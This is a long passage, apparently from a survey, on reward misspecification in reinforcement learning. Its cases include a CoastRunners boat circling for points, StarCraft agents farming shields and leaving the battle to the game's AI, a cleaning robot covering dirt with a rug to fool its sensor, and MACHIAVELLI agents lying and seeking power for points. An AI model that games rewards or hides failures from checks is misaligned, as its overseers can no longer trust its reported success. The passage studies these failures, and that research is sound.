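Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. Baker and colleagues did only one training run per experiment, so they cannot rule out that the two versions of VPT differed partly by luck. To estimate how often checks fail, someone would have to watch a random sample of the episodes recorded as successes in each of many benchmarks.

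## Agents that collected points instead of pursuing the goal

An accurate success check can still lead an agent away from the goal. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent that OpenAI trained to steer a boat hit the targets that earned it points but never finished the race.

### CoastRunners

Most people see the goal of CoastRunners as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

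The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing each lap to arrive just as the targets came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally cannot earn as many points.

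A bonus for finishing might not have been enough either. If crossing the line ends the episode, the bonus has to exceed what the agent could still earn by circling, which depends on how long the episode can last. If one circle took ten seconds and earned 30 points (both numbers are invented), ten minutes of circling would earn 1,800 points.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That is mathematically right, but the points were the game's own score and the agent's whole reward, so there was no correct objective for them to supplement.

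Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever without the lagoon, or if the targets had been in slightly different places. Because the problem also depended on the layout of the course, a designer who read only the scoring rule could not have seen it.

OpenAI suggested three remedies: imitating human players, who nearly all try to finish; having people rate some of the agent's episodes; and training on many racing games so that the agent infers their usual goal. In its post, OpenAI reported no second run with any of these remedies. It also warned that an agent trained on many games where leaving the road is barely penalized might do the same in a setting where it is dangerous.

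### The NetHack Challenge

The best-documented case comes from a 2021 competition in which teams had to write or train a program that could win NetHack. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days.

The organisers ranked entries by the number of ascensions, which was the real goal, then by the median in-game score, then by the mean. In the final round each submission played 4,096 games, and the character's role and race changed from game to game. No submission achieved an ascension, so the median score decided the result.

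Programs with hand-written rules took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, switched between routines for exploring, fighting, healing and eating. Its median score of 5,300 was nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry that used a neural network. Even RAPH used its network only to fight monsters, and its team wrote the rules for everything else by hand. The learned agents had still improved, with a median almost five times that of the organisers' 2020 baseline.

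None of these agents came near winning. When AutoAscend played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest roles, it scored above 30,000 in about one game in 20. It reached the tenth dungeon level or the tenth experience level about as often, though usually not all in the same game. Hambro and colleagues put the average score of a winning human game at 6.98 million, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. But a player can win with a score as low as 12,200, and some of AutoAscend's Valkyries passed that score while still about 40 levels above the Amulet.

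### Why it paid to stay near the top

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the competition "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters there. Hambro and colleagues, who organised the competition, describe this slightly differently, as an "intentional restriction" of agents to the top of the dungeon. Their plots suggest that the first- and third-placed neural entries stayed on the first level except when the character fell through a hole or teleported by accident. RAPH, the first-placed neural entry, had hand-written exploration rules, so at least in that case the team probably decided to camp, rather than the training algorithm.

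Fighting accounts for most of the in-game score, according to RAPH's team, and going deeper adds little. In a run reported in *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to the eleventh level with a beginner's character, prayed when its god would not help, and died with 576 points. The ten levels it descended added fewer than 58 points each on average. In a later game, after building up tools and rules from experience, the same model waited until prayer was safe and scored 25,822 points.

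(The score is right to treat the first of these runs as poor play. Digging to level eleven with a character that cannot survive there is hardly progress towards winning.)

The other reason was that programs were ranked by their median score. Suppose one program stays on the first level and scores 2,000 in every game, while another goes deeper and scores 800 in 60% of its games and 20,000 in the rest. The second program has a mean of 8,480 but a median of only 800, so it loses. Because the organisers rotated the roles, the easiest way for a team to raise its median was to keep weak characters such as Tourists and Healers alive, and weak characters live longest near the top of the dungeon.

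Some programs also stopped playing once they had enough points, to save evaluation time. Hambro and colleagues saw signs of this in entries including RAPH, which quit 46% of its games, and the second-placed hand-written program, which quit 44%. Characters that camp instead of exploring also run out of food, and the organisers think this contributed to the many deaths in which the character had fainted from hunger.

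They concluded that many teams had optimised the score at the expense of progress towards ascension. They suggested that future competitions record achievements along the way instead, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does for human players.

### NetHack since 2021

For several years, agents showed little sign of winning NetHack. On BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the best of the early language models, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% on a scale where ascension (winning the game) is 100%. The best single run by any model on that page reached the third dungeon level.

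In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack, which Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes is the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. The model played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. It also wrote all the software that connected it to the game. Kenny had spent part of the year building such software by hand and watching other models struggle with it.

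Two months later, the software-testing company Antithesis reported a search system that finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack's seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its dungeons. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) write that earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. Their system has a different advantage, because searching for a winning path is easier than surviving a single game without knowing what comes next.

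Neither result meets the standard of ten consecutive ascensions that Küttler and colleagues set in 2020. But ascension is no longer so rare that agents have to be compared by score instead. If the 2021 competition ran again under its old rules, the first criterion might well decide the winner.

### StarCraft and the regrowing shields

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a test of cooperation made up of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

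An untrained team rarely wins, so by default the agents also earn points for damage. They get one point for each point of health or shield they remove, ten for each enemy they kill and 200 for killing them all, according to *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) and *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark. The environment then scales the total so that the maximum should be 20.

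Protoss units, from one of the game's three races, have shields that regenerate when they haven't been hit for a while. The enemy has Protoss units in six of SMAC's 14 listed battles. Samvelyan recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit the shields by holding fire when they could have killed a Protoss unit, waiting for its shield to recover, and shooting the shield down again, over and over.

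The agents earned points when a unit's shield went down and lost none when it came back up. If a shield holds 50 points, shooting it down four extra times earns as much as the bonus for winning the battle. Killing the unit earns ten points, but the agents can then earn no more from its shield.

An ideal team could farm shields until shortly before the time limit, then kill all the enemies and collect the winning bonus as well. The benchmark would record this as an ordinary victory, so a high win rate doesn't prove that agents aren't farming shields, although agents that are still learning would presumably often misjudge the time and lose. Samvelyan gives no figures for rewards or win rates, so we can't tell from his account how much farming shields hurt the agents' performance.

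*SMAClite* warns that regeneration can push the total return above 20, but this can also happen when an agent is trying to win, so returns alone don't show whether it was collecting points instead. Kiting, in which a unit makes enemies chase it while keeping its distance, is one of the skills SMAC is meant to teach. Whenever the kiting unit stops shooting for long enough, the shields of the enemies chasing it recover.

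Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched the exploit but don't say how. The warning in *SMAClite*, published four years after SMAC, suggests that agents could still earn some reward from regrown shields. The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each point that grows back, so that a full cycle of damage and regrowth adds up to zero, as in the telescoping sums of potential-based shaping. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, with no points for damage. That removes this exploit, but early agents trained without the extra points found another, which involved handing control of their units to the game's own AI.

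### Pokémon Red and the animated flowers

In Pokémon Red, a player travels between towns, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions to beat the first gym leader. Whidden, whose account appears in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, therefore rewarded an agent for seeing something new. At each step, his program compared the current screen with a store of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the store.

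This worked at first, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped at a spot in the first town where animated water, flowers and people were on screen. These moved independently, so their combinations kept producing screens that the program had not stored. Waiting there earned rewards more easily than walking to the next town.

Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent no longer earned repeated rewards from the animations and went on to explore the rest of the map. He describes this as an easy fix, and it was, because anyone who watched the agent could see the cause. A higher threshold could also make a new place count as familiar if it looks much like an old one.

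Dharna and colleagues consider another fix, showing the agent that flowers are present but not their exact shape and colour. They suspect the agent might then find some other endless source of novelty in the simplified picture.

### What paying once per episode prevents

If CoastRunners had used the once-only rule of Crafter and the Minecraft diamond task, the boat would have earned points for the three targets in the lagoon only on its first circle. To earn more, it would have had to find other targets. In StarCraft, the same rule would reward agents only the first time they remove each point of an enemy's shield. Agents would then earn nothing for removing shield that had regrown, so the designers would not have to subtract points for regrowth.

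The rule caps the return, so the designer doesn't need to find such a loop beforehand. This helps because designers can miss these loops, as OpenAI did with the lagoon until the agent was circling in it.

But the rule depends on a sensible definition of "the same event". Whidden's agent already earned a reward only once for each stored screen, but his program counted two arrangements of the same flowers as different discoveries, so the list of possible discoveries was practically endless. A fixed list like Crafter's avoids this problem, though it rewards only what the designer thought of.

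Rewarding each achievement only once does not ensure that an agent attempts the hard ones. Craftax used this rule from the start, but agents stayed on the surface until Matthews and colleagues raised the rewards for going underground. The same might happen in NetHack if a competition replaced the score with a list of achievements. The list would remove the endless supply of points from new monsters on the first level, so a program that had finished the early achievements would no longer give up points by going deeper. Teams would still gain by staying near the top if most of the achievements within their reach were there. The outcome would also depend on how achievements were weighted and whether results were summarized by a median or a mean.

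### Steps an agent has to repeat

The once-only rule also removes the direct reward for repeating something useful. A wooden pickaxe in Minecraft takes nine planks, including those for the crafting table and sticks, and one log makes four planks. The agent therefore needs three logs, but under the standard rule it earns a point only for the first.

An agent that plans well will collect more logs anyway, because the pickaxe and everything after it earn larger rewards. An agent that has never made a pickaxe has no such reason. After one log it can make planks and a crafting table and collect those rewards, but then it is stuck until it happens to chop more wood.

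The modified rule used by Kanervisto and colleagues rewards the agent for each needed item until it has enough. In effect, the first, second and third logs become separate achievements. The return still has a ceiling, so the agent can't keep earning reward by collecting more logs, provided that the program doesn't reward it again for replacing logs it has used up.

Their results show little about how much the modified reward helps. A plain agent averaged 3.8 points over five training runs. With the modified reward and a separate learner for each item, the average was 4.5, a gain smaller than the spread across the plain agent's runs. When the researchers also replaced the learned crafting steps with fixed scripts, the average rose to 33.5. They never tested the modified reward on its own, so even the small first gain may have come from splitting the task among separate learners.

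The modified rule also requires the designer to know how many of each item the agent needs. In Minecraft, the designer can get these numbers from the recipes. It is harder to know how many times the agent should repeat something like fighting, because that depends on how strong the character has to be for what comes next.

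## When an episode ends under the wrong condition

In the Minecraft diamond task, some agents reached a diamond but received no reward for it. When a player breaks a block of diamond ore, the diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory and sometimes drops to the ground, where the player has to pick it up. Hafner and colleagues, who developed DreamerV3, had people play the MineRL version of the game and found that the episode ended as soon as the ore broke. Many successful episodes therefore ended before the agent could collect its diamond.

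The competition's published rule ended an episode when the agent obtained a diamond, which does no harm because the diamond is the last item on the list. The code instead tested for broken ore, which can end the episode just before the agent obtains the diamond. As with the phantom crafting tables, the code relied on an event that usually accompanies the right one, but here the error made agents miss a success they had nearly earned.

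Hafner and colleagues removed the condition, so an episode ends only when the player dies or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes of play). An agent that already has its diamond then plays on with almost nothing left to earn, which wastes some computing time but is otherwise harmless.

Suppose an agent breaks diamond ore in 20 of 100 episodes, and in half of those the diamond lands on the ground. The faulty version records 10 diamonds instead of 20. The competition awards 1,024 points for a diamond, so the agent's average score falls by 102.4 points. You couldn't see the problem in a table of success rates, because an episode with a lost diamond looks the same as one in which the agent made an iron pickaxe and never found ore.

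The fault also distorts learning. In this example, breaking ore appears to be worth only half a diamond, and the agent never practises picking a diamond up from the ground because no episode lasts that long. DreamerV3 practises inside a learned model that predicts at every step whether the episode will continue, and it scales all later rewards by that prediction. If trained on the faulty version, the model would predict that the episode ends when the ore breaks, so the agent would treat any later reward as worthless.

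The extent of the damage from the fault is unknown because Hafner and colleagues don't report how often it occurred or what DreamerV3 achieves without the repair, and they changed other parts of the environment at the same time. All ten of their training runs found at least one diamond, but diamonds stayed rare even at the end of training. Losing a share of such rare rewards could slow learning considerably. If the MineRL competitions ran on the same code, their diamond counts are too low as well.

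### What an ending means

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface between agents and their environments. One of the interface's functions determines whether a state ends the episode. The paper notes that this function has no counterpart in the classical mathematical description, in which an agent can go on acting forever. Theorists usually represent an ending as a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero.

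Ending an episode therefore sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. That is too low for an agent standing next to its diamond. It is also better than continuing if the agent faces only penalties, so such an agent may learn to end the episode.

### A battle that went on without the agents

In early experiments with SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, the agents gave up control of the battle, but the episode continued and they got credit for winning. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, describes this in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. His team rewarded agents only for the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. The rewards rose, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

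When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took over the units and fought the battle.

Foerster gives no win rates, but a rough guess at them suggests why this trick raised the reward. An untrained team that loses every battle averages −1. A team that hands its units to the built-in AI, which also commands the enemy, might win about half its battles against an equal army and average 0. Leaving the area takes one simple movement, whereas winning properly requires several agents to coordinate while each sees only its own surroundings. The trick would presumably work less well in the many SMAC battles where the enemy has more units.

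The success check correctly measured which army had won, but not who had been in command. Samvelyan's team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take control. Ending the episode in defeat when the agents left would also have removed the reward for leaving, but an untrained team loses nearly every battle anyway, so at first it would have had little reason to stay.

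Samvelyan and colleagues counted a timeout as a defeat, which also discouraged another way of avoiding the fight, running away until time ran out. If a timeout were instead a draw worth 0, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, a team that wins with probability p would average 2p − 1 by fighting, so any team with less than an even chance would do better to run away.

### The robot that walked on its hips

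Researchers who train simulated robots to walk usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues say this rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and thrash for the rest of the episode, collecting penalties for wasted energy. A learning algorithm scores each action by the rewards that follow it, so those penalties would count against the ten seconds of good walking.

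*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm meant to train robots to move in as many different ways as possible. It sorts policies by the share of time each foot touches the ground and searches for a good policy for every combination. One humanoid robot, for example, jumps forward with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

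The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they also tried removing the height rule. They had assumed a robot couldn't move forward without its feet touching the ground. Without the rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0% of the time.

Whether this is a loophole or a valid solution depends on the purpose of the task. The standard reward in these tasks covers forward progress, stability and low energy use, none of which requires a robot to use its feet. If the designer wants a robot that walks, the height rule is part of the goal, and removing it changes the task. But the rule excludes a valid solution when any fast way of moving would do, as it did for Batra and colleagues, who were looking for variety. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar case in which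 a search algorithm flipped a six-legged robot onto its back, where it moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

It is less clear how much the rule normally hides. In their published experiments, presumably with the rule in place, Batra and colleagues filled 98.67% of a grid of 100 foot-contact combinations for the humanoid. Few combinations were missing, although a robot that moves badly can also fill a place in the grid. The account of the hip-walking robot doesn't give its speed, so hip-walking may not have been a competitive way to move.

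Benchmark designers can avoid some of the confusion by separating the two purposes of a termination rule. If staying upright matters, that requirement should be stated in the task description and reported separately in the results. If the rule only saves time, researchers should occasionally run the task without it to find out what they are missing.

### What dying costs

In Crafter, an agent loses at most 0.9 points for dying itself, but it also loses the chance to unlock more achievements. Dying therefore reduces its total reward much more early in an episode, when most achievements are still available, than later on.

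This may partly explain why 69% of the episodes that Naderi and colleagues recorded ended in lava. By the time their agent was digging for diamonds, it had usually unlocked most of the achievements, so it had little reward left to lose. But lava can also be hard to avoid in dark caves, and nobody has tested whether a larger penalty for dying would make such an agent more careful.

Designers sometimes subtract reward at every step to make an agent hurry. If the agent can die, this penalty can make dying the best policy. Suppose Crafter subtracted 0.01 points per step, and an agent in full health had 9,000 steps left and only one more achievement within reach, eating a plant, which would take 300 steps. These numbers are invented, and the table ignores discounting and the few steps needed to reach the lava.

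| Plan | Points with no charge | Points with 0.01 charged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk into lava at once | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Eat the plant, then walk into lava | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Eat the plant and survive to the time limit | 1.0 | −89.0 |

The penalty changes the agent's best strategy from eating the plant and staying alive to dying immediately. An achievement is worth pursuing only if it takes fewer than 100 steps, and even all 22 achievements cannot make up for the 100 points the agent loses over a full episode.

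The designer could remove the incentive to die by penalizing a dead character for its remaining steps. Every episode would then carry the same 100-point penalty, however long it lasted, so the penalty would no longer encourage the agent to finish quickly either. A per-step penalty works best when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early.

A bonus for each step instead encourages the agent to prolong the episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a standard PPO agent without discounting on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for moving forward and a small bonus for every step it stays upright. The agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

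Many games in the Atari benchmark give the player several lives, and researchers can choose whether an episode ends when the agent loses one life or only when the game is over. If it ends at the first lost life, the agent learns to expect no reward after losing a life, even though the player could have kept scoring.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that the performance of DQN, a standard learning method, can change greatly depending on whether losing a life ends the episode. By default, Gymnasium and Dopamine continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it. Two teams reporting DQN results on the same Atari game may therefore have trained it on different tasks without noticing.

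Castro argues that researchers should state exactly how their code corresponds to the mathematical problem they claim to solve, including when episodes end. The diamond fault supports this, since the code didn't match the published rule. He also recommends benchmarks based on games not designed for reinforcement learning, partly to avoid faulty rewards. This offers less protection than it seems to, because Minecraft and StarCraft II are both commercial games made for human players, and the fault in each case was in the software that researchers had built around the game.

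### Running out of time

A time limit also determines what an agent can earn. The original diamond task allowed 15 minutes, but Hafner and colleagues note that experienced human players need about 20 to get a diamond. MineRL's simplified crafting saves an agent some time, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, some agents that were on their way to a diamond probably ran out of time. DreamerV3 had twice as long, which gave it a better chance than earlier agents had.

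A time limit is sometimes part of the task, as in a race where only the distance covered in a minute counts. In other cases the task has no natural end, and researchers stop the episode only so that the agent can practise from a new starting point. Only the second kind of time limit needs to be handled as a truncation. The agent could have kept earning rewards, so the algorithm should not set the value of future rewards to zero.

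Many algorithms learn by estimating the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. After a step with reward r that leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

- r, if the step ended the episode in a termination
- r + γ × (estimated value of s′), if it did not

Pardo and colleagues show that using the first target after a truncation is a common mistake. Its effect can be large. Suppose an agent earns one point per step by standing still, in a task with no natural end and a discount factor of 0.99. The true value of standing still is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If training stops each episode after 100 steps, the agent sees a 1-in-100 chance that any given step is the last. The estimate then settles at

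1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

An agent with this estimate would prefer an action that earned 60 points and ended the episode to standing still, which is worth far more. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the estimate is about 91, so a long limit does less harm. If the rewards are penalties, the estimate is too high instead, because the agent treats running out of time as the end of the penalties.

If the time limit is part of the task, the first target is correct, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. In the same example, standing still is worth about 63 points at the start of a 100-step episode and one point on the last step, so a single estimate of 50 is wrong at almost every step.

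Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move cost one point, standing still was free, and an episode lasted at most three steps. They trained three agents:

- A standard agent, which treated running out of time as a termination and couldn't see the clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even if it had no time to get there.
- An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stood still.
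- An agent that treated the time limit as a truncation headed for the 50-point goal, however far away it was.

The second agent behaves best if the three steps are part of the task, the third behaves best if they are not, and the standard agent does not behave best in either case.

The same choice produced different behaviour in Hopper. When Pardo and colleagues showed the agent the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. This is sensible if only those 300 steps count, but useless for a robot that has to keep going. When they treated the limit as a truncation instead, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

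The mistake can also do more harm as agents improve, because a weak agent usually falls or dies before time runs out. Pardo and colleagues found that on some robot tasks, a standard agent at first kept up with one that was given the time remaining, but later stopped improving, which they attribute to its reaching the time limit more often. Crafter's limit of 10,000 steps probably matters little for an agent that dies after a few hundred, but it could matter for one that has learned to survive. Crafter counts only what an agent does within those steps, so the limit is part of the task, but its agents are not given the time remaining.

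Gymnasium makes the mistake easier to avoid because it reports termination and truncation as separate signals, though the algorithm still has to use them correctly. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

Another remedy is to let episodes run longer than the period that counts. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, then the rewards missing after k extra steps are worth at most

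r_max × γᵏ / (1 − γ)

If each reward is at most one point and the discount factor is 0.99, running 459 extra steps brings the discounted total of all later rewards below one point. With a discount factor of 0.999, this takes about 6,900 extra steps, so the method needs much more computation for agents that plan far ahead.

Pardo and colleagues note that their correction works for any early stop that is not part of the task, not just for time limits. A researcher could therefore save time by stopping a walking robot's episode when it falls, but estimate the reward it could still earn after the fall instead of counting that reward as zero. But the estimate has to come from experience, and if every episode stops at the fall, the agent never learns that it could have moved on its hips.

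## Experiments with a known gap between reward and goal

Case reports leave out faulty rewards that did no harm. In most cases, nobody had written the intended goal as a formula, so there is no measure of how far the agent fell short. Some researchers therefore create the gap deliberately. They give an agent a proxy reward and compare it with a second reward, usually called the true reward, which represents the intended goal and which the agent never receives.

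### Hiding dirt from a sensor

Osei built a very simple experiment of this kind, in which a cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells. Four cells are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum up a piece of dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. This count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of pieces that end up in the bin.

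Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every piece of dirt it reached, with an average sensor count of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The other carried dirt to the bin, with an average sensor count of 23.9 and an average true reward of 3.6. A learning agent trained on the sensor alone, on a single fixed layout, ended with a count of 23 and no dirt in the bin.

The repaired reward subtracts two points each time the robot covers dirt, and another two if it is still carrying a piece when the episode ends. The agent with the repaired reward also reached a count of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

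Osei proves an identity that explains why the penalty helps. Any piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. If the cost is the number of pieces in the last two places, then over an episode:

rise in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + cost

Leaving aside discounting and the shaping reward, the repaired agent therefore earns

(pieces delivered + cost) − 2 × cost = pieces delivered − cost

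If the penalty were one point instead of two, this reward would equal the true reward. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but the penalty gives it the same information indirectly. This is possible only because Osei knew both ways to cheat and could detect them without error, and a designer who knew that much could reward deliveries directly.

The identity also implies that if training limited cheating to at most K acts per episode, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in the count minus K. Osei did not test this limit, and a robot that does nothing all day would also satisfy it.

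It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were probably essential. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent. Osei reports no agent trained with the demonstrations but without the penalty.

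Osei also writes that the repaired agent no longer abandons dirt. However, its total cost was 1 and it covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece. The penalty for this arrives at step 40, and the agent cannot see the step number. With the discount factor of 0.95, a two-point penalty 14 or more steps away also weighs less than the one point for picking the piece up. (The unrepaired agent's figures don't quite add up either. A count of 23 is a rise of three, but Osei reports a rise of two.)

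### Larger networks, lower true reward

Osei's robot could cheat with a single action, but some gaps between reward and goal stay harmless until an agent is good enough to exploit them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and trained agents on them with neural networks of different sizes. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

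Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of the five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one of these four, a car joins a highway from a ramp. The goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway never had to brake, but the car on the ramp made no progress.

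Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three kinds, and the results differ between them:

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity for the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the world | 1 | 1 |

This is mildly encouraging for achievement lists whose only fault is their weights, but there were only nine proxies, and the table covers only the effect of network size. In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to the true reward's penalty for jerky flying. Larger networks did no harm there, but as training went on, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

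Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward over 30 episodes per agent and in most cases found a clear positive correlation, even for agents whose true reward had dropped. Only the ramp example had a negative correlation. Finding that a proxy tracks the goal on today's agents is therefore little evidence that it will still do so after further training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but not later.

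Automatic detection worked unevenly. Pan and colleagues used three measures of difference to compare the actions of suspect agents with those of a trusted agent. Each measure did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

The count of five also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment was more expensive, though many doctors would consider it the better treatment.

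### Points and harm in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and eight others released in 2023, most closely resembles the achievement lists in this field. It has 134 text adventures in which a player reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. Labels on the actions record whether they involve lying, stealing, killing and so on. According to *AI Deception* (2023), in the original experiments agents trained only to score points reached the most goals and behaved worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving well.

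Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the experiment on ten of the games, training a separate agent for each. They also compared ways to reduce harm. The 2023 team's "artificial conscience" lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value during training if a classifier labels the action harmful. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its probabilities for the available actions with those of a classifier designed to avoid one particular kind of harm.

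In the table, points are a percentage of those available in the game. Violations and power-seeking are percentages of the amounts for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on points, filter at half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
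| Trained on points, filter at full weight | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Small language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| The same, with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the score by only two points. At half weight, the filter reduced violations slightly more but lowered the score by 14 points, nearly half of the total. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method beats the artificial conscience on ethical behaviour, and for single harms the difference is large. At full weight, a filter meant to prevent killing cut killings to 50% of the random level, compared with 102% for the artificial conscience. But an agent that follows the filter completely scores no better than one that acts at random. The filter's main advantage is that it works without retraining the agent.

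Steering an agent away from one harm also changed how often it caused others. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

The amount of reward lost by reducing violations varies. In one game, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

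These averages are weak evidence about text adventures in general. The 2023 team chose its 30 test games because agents trained for points did badly on the measures of harm in them, and Mujtaba and colleagues picked their ten from those 30 for the variety of harms they contain. Their language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, had no training on the games and is far weaker than current models, so its results are weak evidence about those models.

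The gap also differs from the one in Osei's grid because the achievements in MACHIAVELLI really happen. A player who robs somebody in a story about thieves may also be doing what the story's writer intended. The benchmark measures what a list of achievements leaves out, not whether the list is accurate.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from gaming a mis-specified reward, which earns the agent a high reward. An agent with a misgeneralized goal acts competently in a new situation but earns a low reward, because it pursues something that only coincided with the reward during training.

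Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured getting the coin as the goal.

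A success rate can make an agent seem to have partly learned a goal when it has not. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50% of levels. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent died less often on the way.

Langosco and colleagues also examined two parts of each agent, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how valuable a situation is. The estimate was highest at the wall that ends the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so the two parts had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

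Another of their games resembles a short chain of achievements. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

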